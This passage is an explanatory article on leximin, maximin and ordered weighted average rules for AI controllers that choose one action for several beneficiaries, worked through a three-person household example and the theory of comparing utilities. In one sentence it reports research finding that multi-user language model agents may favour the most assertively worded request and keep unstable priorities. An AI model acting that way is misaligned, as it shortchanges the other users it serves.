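# Choosing actions for several beneficiaries by leximin or ordered weighted average welfare

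## Serving several people with one action

Leximin and the ordered weighted average are two rules for choosing one action on behalf of several people. Both compare how well each person would fare under each available action, and both favour whoever would fare worst. Leximin gives that person absolute priority, while the ordered weighted average gives them extra weight, in an amount that can be adjusted. Philosophers and economists developed much of the theory to judge incomes and institutions. It also applies to software that decides for many people at once, which usually adds up everyone's benefits and takes the action with the largest total.

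An AI controller is a program that repeatedly chooses actions in an environment. It might decide which road at a junction gets the green light, whose job runs next on a shared computing cluster, or who in a household has the car on Saturday. A single choice affects everybody. When the main road gets the green light, drivers on the side road have to wait. The people the controller should serve are its *beneficiaries*. A group, such as a laboratory with a single account on the cluster, can count as one beneficiary.

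*Weighted Fairness in Multi-User Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling* (Lucet, Benabbou and colleagues, 2026) describes constellations of satellites that space agencies, laboratories or countries fund together. Each satellite can take only so many images and needs time to turn between targets, so an image for one funder may rule out an image for another. Similar conflicts arise in office work. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that take requests from several users at once, for example to find a meeting time. Training usually assumes one user with one objective, so it supplies no explicit rule for settling conflicts between users. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model may then favor the most assertively worded request. They tested 26 models, and the leading ones often failed to keep a stable order of priority when users'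 aims conflicted.

### The running example and the sum rule

Suppose an assistant serves a household of three, Ana, Ben and Chi, and must choose one of four plans for the week. A *utility* is a number for how good a plan is for one person, with higher numbers better. The *utility vector* of an action lists these numbers, one per beneficiary. Assume for now that one scale from 0 to 100 fits all three people, so that 40 for Ana is as good as 40 for Ben. This is a large assumption that needs its own defence.

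| Action | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 95 | 195 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 90 | 175 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 62 | 162 |
| D | 42 | 42 | 43 | 127 |

The *sum rule* chooses the action with the largest total, which is A. With a fixed number of beneficiaries, choosing the largest average gives the same result. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, give an equivalent test, under which a move is acceptable if the gainers together gain at least as much as the losers lose. Going from B to A, Ben gains 45 and Chi gains 5, while Ana loses 30. Only the net gain of 20 matters under the sum rule, so it favours A even though Ana was already the worst-off of the three.

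Adding up the beneficiaries' utilities is the default partly out of habit. D'Aspremont and Gevers call the sum perhaps the most popular formula for social evaluation since the days of Jeremy Bentham, who began to promote it in 1789. Adding also suits standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a single numerical reward, because it combines many utilities into one number. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) report that designers generally sum or average users' utilities when a system affects many users. Lucet and colleagues report that the large majority of the satellite scheduling literature maximises the sum of rewards.

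The formula is also easy to adapt. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies an AI agent that acts for several principals (the people who delegate to it) and uses their total payoff as the benchmark. If one principal should count double, the designer doubles that principal's rewards before adding. Yang and colleagues formulate their problem as such a weighted sum, with a priority weight for each user and hard limits on authority and privacy.

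The philosopher Richard Hare held that giving equal weight to the equal interests of all parties leads to utilitarianism, the moral doctrine behind the sum rule. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, disputes this with an example about dividing income. One person, because of a disability, gets half the utility that another person gets from any given income. The sum rule then gives the disabled person less income as well. For example, if the other person's utility is the square root of income and there are 100 units to divide, the total is largest when the disabled person gets 20 units and the other gets 80. The disabled person then has a quarter of the other's utility, compared with half under an equal split.

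Whether such a result is unjust depends on what the utilities measure, but it can occur in other settings too. Siddique and colleagues warn that maximizing total utility may require the controller to sacrifice somebody, as it does with Ana in the household.

### Three conditions on a rule

A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one beneficiary better off and nobody worse off, as when (40, 45, 90) changes to (40, 50, 90). Nearly everyone wants a rule to favor such changes, because rejecting one means giving up a benefit that someone could have had without making anyone worse off. In the household, however, this requirement settles very little, because no action in the table is a Pareto improvement on any other. D is best for Ana, while A is best for Ben and Chi. Ana is indifferent between B and C, but Ben and Chi disagree about which is better.

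*Anonymity* requires that it make no difference who receives which utility. The vectors (10, 90, 95) and (95, 10, 90) count as equally good because they contain the same utilities in a different order. Siddique and colleagues call this condition impartiality and justify it on the grounds that equals deserve equal treatment. Anonymity is the wrong condition when beneficiaries have unequal claims. Lucet and colleagues consider three satellite users who hold shares of one sixth, one third and one half in a project. An anonymous rule scores the utilities (10, 5, 1) and (1, 5, 10) equally, although the second vector gives the largest benefit to the largest shareholder. Their modified rule, which accounts for the shares, scores the second vector about twice as high as the first. Ana, Ben and Chi have equal claims, so anonymity is reasonable for them.

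Under the *transfer principle*, also called the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off person is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their order. If 10 points move from Chi to Ben in action B, (40, 45, 90) becomes (40, 55, 80). The total is still 175, so the sum rule ranks the two vectors equally, but the transfer principle ranks the second higher. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the broader point that a plain sum satisfies efficiency and impartiality but generally fails equity.

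The transfer principle covers only transfers in which the recipient gains as much as the giver loses. Moving from B to C gives Ben 15 points but takes 28 from Chi, so someone can accept the principle and still prefer B.

### Maximin and leximin

*Maximin* chooses the action whose worst-off beneficiary has the highest utility. The lowest utilities under the four actions are 10, 40, 40 and 42, so maximin picks D. Compared with C, D gives Ana 2 more points, Ben 18 fewer and Chi 19 fewer.

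Now suppose that plan D is no longer available. B and C tie at 40, so maximin does not rank one above the other. The tie reflects a wider defect in the rule, which ignores everyone except the worst-off. Maximin would also be indifferent between B and a version of B that cut Chi from 90 to 45 for no reason. It also fails to prefer the 10-point transfer from Chi to Ben, because Ana has 40 either way.

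*Leximin* repairs this by continuing down the list. Sen defines it in the way a person would apply it by hand:

1. Sort each action's utilities from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the lowest utilities. If they differ, the action with the higher one is better.
3. If they are equal, compare the second lowest, then the third, and so on until two differ.
4. If the vectors match at every position, the actions are equally good.

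With D available, leximin picks the same action as maximin, because step 2 already settles the choice. Without D, the comparison of B and C continues to the second position, where C's 60 is higher than B's 45, so leximin picks C. Chi's 28-point loss does not affect the choice, because the comparison stops before the third position. The name is short for "lexicographic maximin". Dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter that differs.

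Leximin meets all three conditions. If someone gains and no one loses, at least one entry of the sorted vector rises and none falls. Sorting removes the names, so it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. A transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises a lower entry than the one it reduces.

### The ordered weighted average

An *ordered weighted average* (OWA) also sorts the utilities, but then lets every position count. Write u₍₁₎ for the lowest utility, u₍₂₎ for the second lowest and so on up to u₍ₙ₎, the highest among n beneficiaries. With weights w₁ to wₙ, none of them negative and together equal to 1, the value of an action is

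W(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎.

Position 1 is always the worst-off. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the household's four plans come out as follows.

| Action | Calculation | OWA value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 95 | 51.0 |
| B | 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 45 + 0.2 × 90 | 51.5 |
| C | 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 62 | 50.4 |
| D | 0.5 × 42 + 0.3 × 42 + 0.2 × 43 | 42.2 |

This OWA ranks B first, half a point ahead of A, but modestly different weights would change the choice. D comes last by a wide margin because Ana's extra 2 points add only 1 point at her weight of 0.5, far too little to offset Ben's and Chi's losses.

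The weights belong to positions in the sorted vector, unlike the priority weights in Yang and colleagues' sum, which belong to people. The table doesn't show this difference because Ana never does better than Ben, and Ben never does better than Chi, in any of the four plans. If a plan gave (90, 40, 45), the sorted vector would be (40, 45, 90), the same as for B, and the weight of 0.5 would go to Ben. A controller therefore has to sort again for every action it considers.

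The OWA formula does not by itself protect the worst-off, since weights of (0, 0, 1) would score each action by its best-off beneficiary alone. The kind of OWA that matters for fairness is *generalized Gini welfare*, whose weights are all positive and fall from the worst-off to the best-off. Siddique and colleagues explain that it satisfies the three conditions because positive weights mean that a gain for anyone raises the value, sorting makes names irrelevant, and falling weights reward transfers from better-off to worse-off people. Action B moves 10 points from Chi, in position 3, to Ben, in position 2. Each point is worth 0.2 in position 3 and 0.3 in position 2, so the value rises by 1 point, from 51.5 to 52.5.

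The other rules lie on the boundary of this family. Equal weights give the average, and hence the same choice as the sum rule. A weight of 1 on the first position and 0 elsewhere gives maximin. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes leximin as the limit when the ratio of each weight to the next grows towards infinity, so that no gain in a better-off position can make up for a loss in a worse-off one. Some definitions of the family are broader. d'Aspremont and Gevers allow neighbouring weights to be equal and later ones to be zero, so their generalized Gini family includes the sum rule and maximin.

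With all four plans available, the sum rule picks A, the OWA with these weights picks B, and maximin and leximin both pick D. C wins only if D is removed and the rule is leximin.

### Where the rules came from

The concern with the worst-off is known mainly through the philosopher John Rawls's book *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Sen points out that Rawls measured advantage by social primary goods, which include basic liberties and other things any rational person would presumably want. Rawls did not propose to maximise the lowest utility, though many economists have read him that way.

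The economist Amartya Sen largely developed the version in terms of utility. Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls’ influence and counter-influence on Sen*, traces it to a course on social justice that Sen taught at Harvard in 1968 with Rawls and the economist Kenneth Arrow. In a 1974 paper, Sen compared the sum rule with maximin and its lexicographic extension, which he named leximin in 1976. There is also a hint of the other family in the 1974 paper. Minimising the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, met all three of Sen's conditions for dividing a cake, while neither the sum rule nor the two Rawlsian rules did.

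*Generalized gini inequality indices* (Weymark, 1981) extended the Gini index into a family of inequality measures, and the welfare function with falling weights is named after that family.

The ordered weighted average (OWA) was developed separately, in research on machine intelligence. Yager (1988), in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking*, introduced it to combine several criteria into one overall judgement of an option. A strict "and" requires the option to satisfy every criterion, so the worst score decides, while an "or" requires only one, so the best score decides. OWA covers the range between these two. Emrouznejad and Marra (2014), in *Ordered weighted averaging operators 1988-2014*, traced citations through the later literature and found that research on OWA starts from Yager's paper. Generalized Gini welfare, although seven years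 older, is mathematically a special case of OWA.

The separate origins led to conflicting notation. Yager's convention sorts values from highest to lowest, so position 1 is the best-off person. The weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) then give A a value of 76.5 and B 66.5, and the household gets A, the plan that leaves Ana with 10. Reversing the weights to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) restores the original values and the choice of B. Anyone who borrows an OWA formula or code should check which end it sorts from before setting the weights.

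## Listing the beneficiaries and putting their utilities on one scale

The household table is based on the assumptions that Ana, Ben and Chi are the people to serve and that one scale from 0 to 100 fits all three. Someone has to settle both before applying any rule, and either can change which plan wins.

### Who is on the list

The people who use a system, the people it affects and the people whose judgements shaped it are often different people. Developers tune language models on the judgements of annotators, who compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. A small set of annotators then stands in for a much broader population of users. If the annotators disagree because they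 want different things, the developer has settled a conflict between beneficiaries without listing them.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that all relevant stakeholders negotiate the standards for an AI system in its particular role. This is meant to replace adding up preferences, but a system's role also helps identify its beneficiaries. A household assistant serves the household, and a cluster scheduler serves the account holders.

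Mistakes in the list tend to do more harm under leximin than under the sum rule. Suppose the household has a lodger, Dov, who would be at 5 under plans B, C and D and at 6 under A. If he is on the list, leximin picks A, because its lowest utility, 6, is higher than that of any other plan. His one-point gain outweighs the 30 points Ana loses compared with B. The sum rule picks A with or without him, and adding him only widens A's lead over B from 20 points to 21. Leaving someone out can do as much harm. If Dov would be at 20 under D and at 50 under the other plans, leximin picks D when he is missing from the list and C when he is on it.

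The list also has to be the same for every action. If actions change how many people there are, the action with the largest total utility may not be the one with the largest average utility. D'Aspremont and Gevers treat that case as a separate extension of the theory.

### Individuals or groups

Treating a group as one beneficiary usually means giving it the average utility of its members, and an average doesn't show how badly off the worst-off member is. Suppose one group has two members with utilities of 5 and 95, so its average is 50, and a second group has two members who are both at 45. The controller can either raise both members of the second group to 49 or raise the person at 5 to 35.

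| Action | First group | Second group | Group averages | Lowest individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the second group | 5, 95 | 49, 49 | 50 and 49 | 5 |
| Help the person at 5 | 35, 95 | 45, 45 | 65 and 45 | 35 |

Maximin over groups helps the two people at 45 in the second group, since 49 is greater than 45, and leaves the person at 5 where they were. Maximin over individuals helps the person at 5 instead.

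Averaging a group's utilities does little harm when its members fare alike. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) relies on this when it sorts people into "user types" whose members have similar rewards. Developers who find groups by clustering preference data also hope the members will be similar. If the members differ, the controller can list them separately or score each group by its worst-off member. Sometimes it can do neither. For example, a scheduler that sees only one account per laboratory can protect laboratories, but not a student whose jobs always go last within one.

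The designer must also decide how to account for group size. If a designer adds up group averages and counts each group once, a member of a two-person group has five times the influence of a member of a ten-person group. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* takes the expected reward across user types as the natural choice, on the grounds that other weightings treat people unequally and need a strong justification. Leximin over groups ignores size, so it will help a group of one with a utility of 45 before a group of a thousand with a utility of 46.

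### Level comparisons and gain comparisons

Once the beneficiaries are listed, we need to decide which comparisons between them the utilities must support. A *level comparison* is a judgement that one person is better off than another, for example that Ben under D is better off than Ana under C. A *gain comparison* is a judgement that one person gains more from a change than another loses. Neither implies the other. For example, a parent may be sure that one child is worse off than another but not know which of them would gain more from a music lesson.

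d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which rules depend on which judgements. They imagine a planner with a table of everyone's utilities. An *invariance condition* lists the changes to the numbers that carry no information, and it requires the planner's ranking of the actions to stay the same after any of them. Temperature scales work in this way. Converting a weather table from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes every number, but it doesn't change which city is hottest or which one warmed the most.

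They describe six such conditions and show that these reduce to four. One reduction requires the ranking of two actions to depend only on people's utilities under those two actions, which leaves two relevant utilities per person. Comparing the sizes of one person's gains takes at least three utilities, so information about those sizes is useless unless it can be compared with someone else's.

| What may change without affecting the choice | Comparisons left between people | Rules that qualify |
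|---|---|---|
| Each person's numbers separately, if that person's own order of the actions stays the same | None | None of the three |
| Each person's zero separately, with one unit for everyone | Gains | Sum rule |
| Everyone's numbers by the same formula, if the formula keeps them in order | Levels | Leximin |
| The zero and the unit, for everyone together | Levels and gains | Sum rule, leximin, OWA |

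The household example shows both failures. First, if someone sets Ana's zero in the wrong place and all her utilities rise by 40, every plan's total also rises by 40, so the sum rule still picks A. But in most plans Ana is no longer the worst-off. The lowest utilities become 50 in A, 45 in B, 60 in C and 42 in D, so leximin now picks C instead of D.

Taking the square root of every utility in the original table preserves the order of all twelve numbers, so leximin still picks D. The totals become about 22.4 for A, 22.5 for B, 21.9 for C and 19.5 for D, so the sum rule now picks B instead of A. Square roots shrink differences between high numbers more than differences between low ones, so what Ben and Chi gain from A no longer makes up for what Ana loses.

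An OWA with the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can fail in both ways, because the order of the weights depends on utility levels and the weighted sum depends on the size of gains. Adding 40 to Ana's utilities changes the choice from B to A. If we take square roots of the utilities, B still wins narrowly, but if we take logarithms, C wins.

Both kinds of comparison can be wrong by some amount without changing the choice, but in this household a much smaller error changes leximin's choice than the sum rule's. Raising Ana's utilities by 2 points is enough to change leximin's choice from D to C, because the lowest utilities in C and D then tie at 42 and the second-lowest is much higher in C. The sum rule chooses A until a point for Ana is worth more than 1⅔ points for the others.

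One could argue for leximin on the grounds that level comparisons are easier to obtain, but d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that they are. They think that once a planner allows any comparisons between people, the natural condition is the last one in the table, which permits both kinds. This is an impression, not a theorem, and it seems doubtful in extreme cases. Most people would agree that someone in constant pain is worse off than someone in comfort, but few could quantify the difference.

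Misplaced zeros are a practical problem for systems that learn utilities from choices. In the standard model, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 40 to all of a person's rewards leaves every predicted choice the same, so a developer cannot work out where that person's zero belongs from such data, however much they collect. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that if a rule must rank answers the same way under every set of rewards that fits the preference data, then under weak technical assumptions it has to be a weighted sum, give or take a constant. Maximin is not a weighted sum, so a developer who wants to use it needs another source of level comparisons.

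### Ways to set the scale

To put utilities on one scale, designers usually rescale each person's utilities to a standard spread, measure gains from a baseline, or replace utility with something they can observe. The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of rule. Every row in the table below describes the same household, and the OWA weights are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Scale | Sum rule | OWA | Leximin |
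|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0 to 100 | A | B | D |
| Each person's range set to 0–1 | A | A | C |
| The same, after adding a plan that everyone likes least | B | B | C |
| Each person's mean set to 0 and variance to 1 | A | B | C |
| Gains over fallback levels of 10, 52 and 52 | A | A | C |
| Gains over fallback levels of 0, 52 and 52 | A | A | A |

**Scaling by each person's range** gives everyone's worst available action 0 and their best 1. Ana's utilities run from 10 to 42, so her 40 for action B becomes (40 − 10) / (42 − 10), or about 0.94. This assumes that everyone has equally much at stake, so it favours people with little at stake by stretching their small differences the most. It also erases the original levels. Ana at 42 now scores 1, while Ben at 60 scores 0.38. A rule that protects the lowest score will therefore protect Ben, because "worst-off" now means furthest from one's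 own best option.

D'Aspremont and Gevers report Arrow's objection that adding an alternative everyone considers worst can change which alternative ranks first. Here, adding a fifth plan that gives all three people 0 lowers the bottom of each person's range, and the sum rule's choice moves from A to B. D'Aspremont and Gevers reply that the objection is weaker if the set of alternatives already includes the worst outcome each person could imagine, because nothing can then extend the range.

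*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* finds a different bias in scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1. If one person finds every plan either fine or terrible, and another finds nearly all plans middling apart from a rare triumph and a rare disaster, an everyday choice may put almost the whole range at stake for the first person and only a small part of it for the second. The first person therefore usually prevails. The paper illustrates this with moral theories, which pose the same mathematical problem as people. In its example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories have the same range, one lie counts as much as the ten billion lives, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door to save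 her family.

The paper tentatively favors scaling each person's utilities to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A person who sorts everything into fine and terrible has a high variance for their range, so this method reduces their influence. Sen objected to the 0-to-1 range because other schemes are just as symmetrical, such as giving the worst option 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1. The paper replies that a method should also give each party an equal say. Sen's alternative does not do this, because it treats a person with a few very good options differently from one with a few very bad options. Equal variance alone does not make people's utility levels comparable, so the household table also sets each person's mean to 0. Leximin then protects whoever is furthest below their own average.

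Any of these methods can use either the options available today or all the options a person might ever face. Using today's options is easier, but it treats every decision as mattering equally to everyone, and the paper shows that it can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A when each pair comes up separately. Using all possible options avoids both faults but requires knowledge that a designer seldom has, such as where having the car on Saturday ranks among everything that could happen to Ben.

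**Gains over a baseline.** A designer can instead count only what each person gains over a baseline, such as the status quo or what they would have without an agreement. Suppose that without a shared plan Ana would be at 10 and Ben and Chi at 52 each. The gains are then 0, 38 and 43 under A, and 30, 8 and 10 under C. Leximin picks C because its smallest gain is 8, while A's is 0 and both B and D leave Ben worse off than he would be with no plan. Subtracting a baseline never changes which action the sum rule picks, since every total falls by the same amount.

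Measuring gains from a baseline takes existing inequality as given. Ana has the lowest utility under C, but her gain of 30 makes her look like the best-off of the three. The method also favors people who have strong fallback positions or can worsen someone else's. If Ben and Chi could credibly threaten to leave Ana at 0 without a plan, her gains would all rise by 10. The lowest gain would then be 10 under A and 8 under C, so leximin would pick A, leaving Ana 30 points worse off than under C even though no plan had changed.

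John Nash's bargaining solution also starts from a status quo, but it multiplies the gains together. Doubling all of one person's utilities doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same and nobody has to compare units. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that the formula ranks only alternatives that leave everyone better off than the status quo. With the original fallback levels, only C leaves everyone better off.

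Machine learning uses baselines too. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) considers language models trained by maximin over several learned reward functions. If one function gives lower scores than the others for every answer, the result depends largely on that function. In the household, subtracting 90 from all of Ben's utilities would likewise make him the lowest in every plan, and maximin would pick his favourite, A. Some developers subtract each function's minimum, and others rescale by the mean and standard deviation. Wang and colleagues subtract a kind of average of the model's scores from before this training, weighted towards its better answers. After that, no function lies entirely above or below another. For a given prompt, they subtract the same number from all of a function's scores, which moves the zero but does not change the gaps between answers, even very wide ones.

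**A measured quantity**, such as minutes of waiting, income or hours with the car, can stand in for utility. Levels and gains can then be taken from records, and d'Aspremont and Gevers mention the argument that, where chance plays no part, consumption is the only measure with hard evidence behind it. Using minutes of waiting assumes that a minute is the same burden for everyone, which favours people who cope easily and works against those for whom waiting is painful or dangerous.

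Sen's example of dividing income shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The sum rule gave 20 of the 100 units to the disabled person, who gets less utility from any given income. Leximin over the same utilities gives them 80, which makes the two people equally well off. If income is the measure, leximin gives each person 50.

Even when utility is based on a measured quantity such as waiting time, a designer using the sum rule must still compare gains, for example by deciding whether the tenth minute of waiting is worse than the first. Leximin doesn't require this comparison, provided that longer waits are always worse and that the same curve relates waiting time to utility for everyone.

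### Whether utilities can be compared at all

Many economists would reject putting different people's utilities on one scale. In the theory of choice, a utility only records one person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. For example, Ana's least preferred plan, A, could get a utility of 0 and her favourite, D, a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between plan B and a gamble with a 94% chance of D and a 6% chance of A, then B gets 0.94. This procedure doesn't use Ben's preferences, and any other zero and unit would predict Ana's choices equally well. So we can't use these numbers to tell whether Ana gains more than Ben loses, or whether she is worse off than he is.

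This is right about numbers that come from choices alone, and it is a good reason not to put such numbers straight into leximin or an OWA. But Arrow himself described another source of evidence, which he called *extended sympathy*: a judgement that it is better to be oneself in one situation than to be another person in another. Someone who would rather be Ben under D than Ana under A has made a level comparison, which is the kind that leximin needs. Judges may differ, however. The economist John Harsanyi expected that people stripped of their personal characteristics would share one fundamental preference, but d'Aspremont and Gevers leave open whether this could prevent severe disagreement.

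Another reply is to stop claiming that the scale reports facts. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes three reasons a designer might give everyone the same range. The designer might believe that people's best and worst outcomes really are equally good and bad. They might accept that some people feel more strongly but refuse them extra influence out of fairness. Or they might think there is no fact of the matter and want a workable basis for agreement. Only the first reason conflicts with the economists' objection. The other two make the scale a rule about influence, so a designer who adopts one should not describe the person with the lowest score as the worst-off in any deeper sense.

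Refusing to compare people's utilities also has a drawback, which follows from Arrow's impossibility theorem as d'Aspremont and Gevers restate it. Suppose a rule makes no comparisons between people, ranks any two actions using only the utilities from those two, and accepts every Pareto improvement. Then it must be a dictatorship, in which the same person's strict preferences always prevail. A household assistant following such a rule would always do what Ben wants, or always do what Ana wants.

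Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that combined preferences may fail to track people's welfare. A perfect method of comparison would not remove this problem. Ana, for example, may ask for little because she is used to having little. Rawls's primary goods and Sen's *capabilities*, meaning what a person is actually able to do and be, both avoid the problem. They allow an observer to judge who is worse off without measuring the strength of anyone's desires, but someone then has to decide which goods or abilities belong in the index and how much each one counts.

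## Leximin and what it protects

If Ana, Ben and Chi accept the original scale from 0 to 100, leximin guarantees that none of them ends up below 42, the lowest utility under plan D. In general, this floor is the highest minimum utility that any available action can reach. If every plan left somebody at 5 or lower, leximin could guarantee no more than 5.

Leximin protects whoever is worst off, not a particular person. Ben would have 60 under plan C, but leximin does not guarantee him that level, and he has 42 under plan D.

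Leximin also avoids the waste that maximin allows when someone above the minimum could gain without anyone losing. But it isn't meant to equalize welfare, and it ranks (41, 90, 95) above (40, 40, 40).

This protection has a price, which depends on how far Ana has already risen.

| Move | Ana gains | Ben and Chi lose together | Points lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 30 | 50 | 1.7 |
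| A to C | 30 | 63 | 2.1 |
| C to D | 2 | 37 | 18.5 |
| B to D | 2 | 50 | 25 |

Ana's first 30 points take fairly little from Ben and Chi. Her last 2 take 37 points from them compared with C, so the household's total falls by 35. Under leximin, that move is an improvement just like the others, and it would still be one if Ana gained only a hundredth of a point.

### The premises behind leximin

Few people would accept such an exchange rate if someone simply proposed it. The theoretical case for leximin instead starts from conditions that look modest one at a time. Theorem 5 of d'Aspremont and Gevers uses four:

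1. **Independence.** The ranking of two actions depends only on people's utilities under those two actions.
2. **Pareto.** Pareto improvements count as better. If each person is as well off under one action as under the other, the two rank equally.
3. **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who has which utility.
4. **Hammond equity.** Suppose two people disagree about two actions, everyone else is indifferent, and one of the two is worse off than the other under both actions. Then the action that the worse-off person prefers is better.

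The theorem states that leximin is the only rule that meets all four conditions. The last condition is named after the economist Peter Hammond, whose own version is slightly weaker than the theorem's.

Theorem 5 relies mainly on Hammond equity, which takes no account of how much each person gains or loses, even when the planner has that information. Somebody who thinks a large loss for Ben can outweigh a tiny gain for Ana already rejects this axiom, so the theorem is unlikely to change their mind.

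Theorem 7 derives leximin without assuming Hammond equity. It keeps independence, Pareto and anonymity, and assumes that the planner can compare welfare levels but not gains. It adds *separability*, which means that people unaffected by a choice do not influence it. It also excludes *leximax*, the mirror image of leximin, which gives absolute priority to the best-off.

A two-person conflict shows why these conditions are enough. Suppose Ana would have 42 under one action and 40 under the other, while Ben would have 50 and 60, and Chi is indifferent. A planner who can compare only levels knows just the order of these four numbers. Stretching the scale could give Ana 49 or 10 and Ben 50 or 51 without changing that order. Ana would now gain 39 points from the first action and Ben would lose 1, but the planner must still decide the conflict the same way as before. The planner must therefore always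 favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off one.

(42, 50) and (40, 60) cannot tie. If they did, (41, 50) would also tie with (40, 60), because the four welfare levels stay in the same order when 42 is replaced by 41. (42, 50) and (41, 50) would then be equally good, which violates Pareto. Separability extends the result to any welfare level for Chi, and excluding leximax leaves only leximin.

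D'Aspremont and Gevers's Theorem 3 derives the sum rule from very similar premises. It also assumes independence, Pareto and anonymity, but now the planner can compare people's gains and not their levels. Consider the vectors (1, 5) and (3, 3). Because the zero point of each person's scale is arbitrary, the planner can subtract 1 from both of the first person's numbers and 3 from both of the second person's without changing the ranking. This gives (0, 2) and (2, 0), which tie by anonymity, so the original vectors tie too. Repeating this method shows that any two vectors with equal totals tie. By Pareto, larger totals then rank above smaller ones.

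| Condition | Sum rule | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, Pareto and anonymity | Assumed | Assumed |
| Separability | Satisfied | Assumed in Theorem 7 |
| The rule is not leximax | Satisfied | Assumed in Theorem 7 |
| Only gain comparisons count | Assumed | Violated |
| Only level comparisons count | Violated | Assumed in Theorem 7 |

The two rules therefore differ only in which comparisons the planner may use. This weakens Theorem 7 as an argument for leximin in a household whose scale supports both kinds of comparison, because the planner would need a moral reason to discard what they know about gains. Hammond equity could be that reason, but the argument would then rest on Hammond equity again.

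Some of the premises that leximin and the sum share are also more restrictive than they look. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that independence and Pareto together make utilities the only relevant information about an action. If Ben promised Ana the car, or Ana had it last Saturday, that can affect the choice only if it changes someone's utility. Sen makes a similar complaint about desert in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*. Under either rule, the framework leaves no way to argue that the better-off person earned the extra gain.

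### From two people to a crowd

Hammond equity covers only conflicts between two people, but together with the other premises it settles conflicts between one person and any number of others. An example starts with the utilities (2, 10, 10).

1. Change (2, 10, 10) to (2.5, 4, 10). The first person gains 0.5, the second loses 6 and the third is unaffected. The first person is worse off than the second both before and after, so Hammond equity approves.
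2. Change (2.5, 4, 10) to (3, 4, 4). The first person gains another 0.5, the third loses 6 and the second is unaffected. Hammond equity approves again.

If each vector is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Between the first and the last, one person gains 1 point and two others lose 6 each. The same argument works with a thousand others, in a thousand steps that each give the one person 0.001 points. That person gains 1 point in total, and the thousand others lose 6,000 between them. The intermediate vectors don't have to be available as actions, because under independence their availability doesn't affect how the first and last vectors rank.

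Sen proved a general version of this result in 1976, and Hammond also showed in *Equity in Two Person Situations* (1979) that equity in two-person conflicts carries over to all choices. Sen finds the two-person condition appealing when nobody can compare gains. He is much less willing to accept its consequence, and asks whether one person's preference should prevail over everyone else's in a community of a billion.

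The sum rule does not extend from pairs to groups in this way. If one person would gain 5 and two others would lose 3 each, the first person's gain outweighs either loss alone, but not both together. Under leximin, the number of people with opposing interests never affects the choice.

A planner can block the chain by accepting Hammond equity only when the worse-off person gains at least a tenth of what the other person loses. Both steps above fail this test because each takes 12 points for every point it gives. No chain of permitted steps can take more than ten points for each point that the worst-off person gains, however many people it involves. This limit requires comparing gains between people, which Theorem 7 excludes.

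A planner could also reject separability. Sen points out that narrowing the gap between two people clearly increases equality when they are the whole community, but less clearly when there are others. Step 1, for example, narrows the gap between the first two people from 8 to 1.5 but opens a gap of 6 between the second and third, who were equal before. The Gini coefficient of the three utilities rises from 0.24 to 0.30, so by that measure a step justified by Hammond equity increases inequality.

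Barrett (2020) argues that no known proof supports maximin as a balance between equality and efficiency. He holds that any reasonable idea of equality has a formal property that, when added to the assumptions of any existing proof of maximin, turns the proof into an impossibility result. Leximin therefore looks easier to defend as priority for the worst-off than as a concern for equality.

### Harsanyi's cases and Rawls's reply

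Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. He called this imagined situation the *original position* and argued that people in it would use maximin, because any of them might turn out to be the worst-off. Harsanyi criticized Rawls's view because he thought the consequences of maximin were bad enough to discredit it.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) replies that maximin is a poor way to choose under uncertainty. Someone who followed it would refuse an excellent job in Chicago and keep a dull one in New York, because the flight to Chicago might crash. He argues that people in the original position would instead assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise their expected utility, which leads to the rule with the highest average utility.

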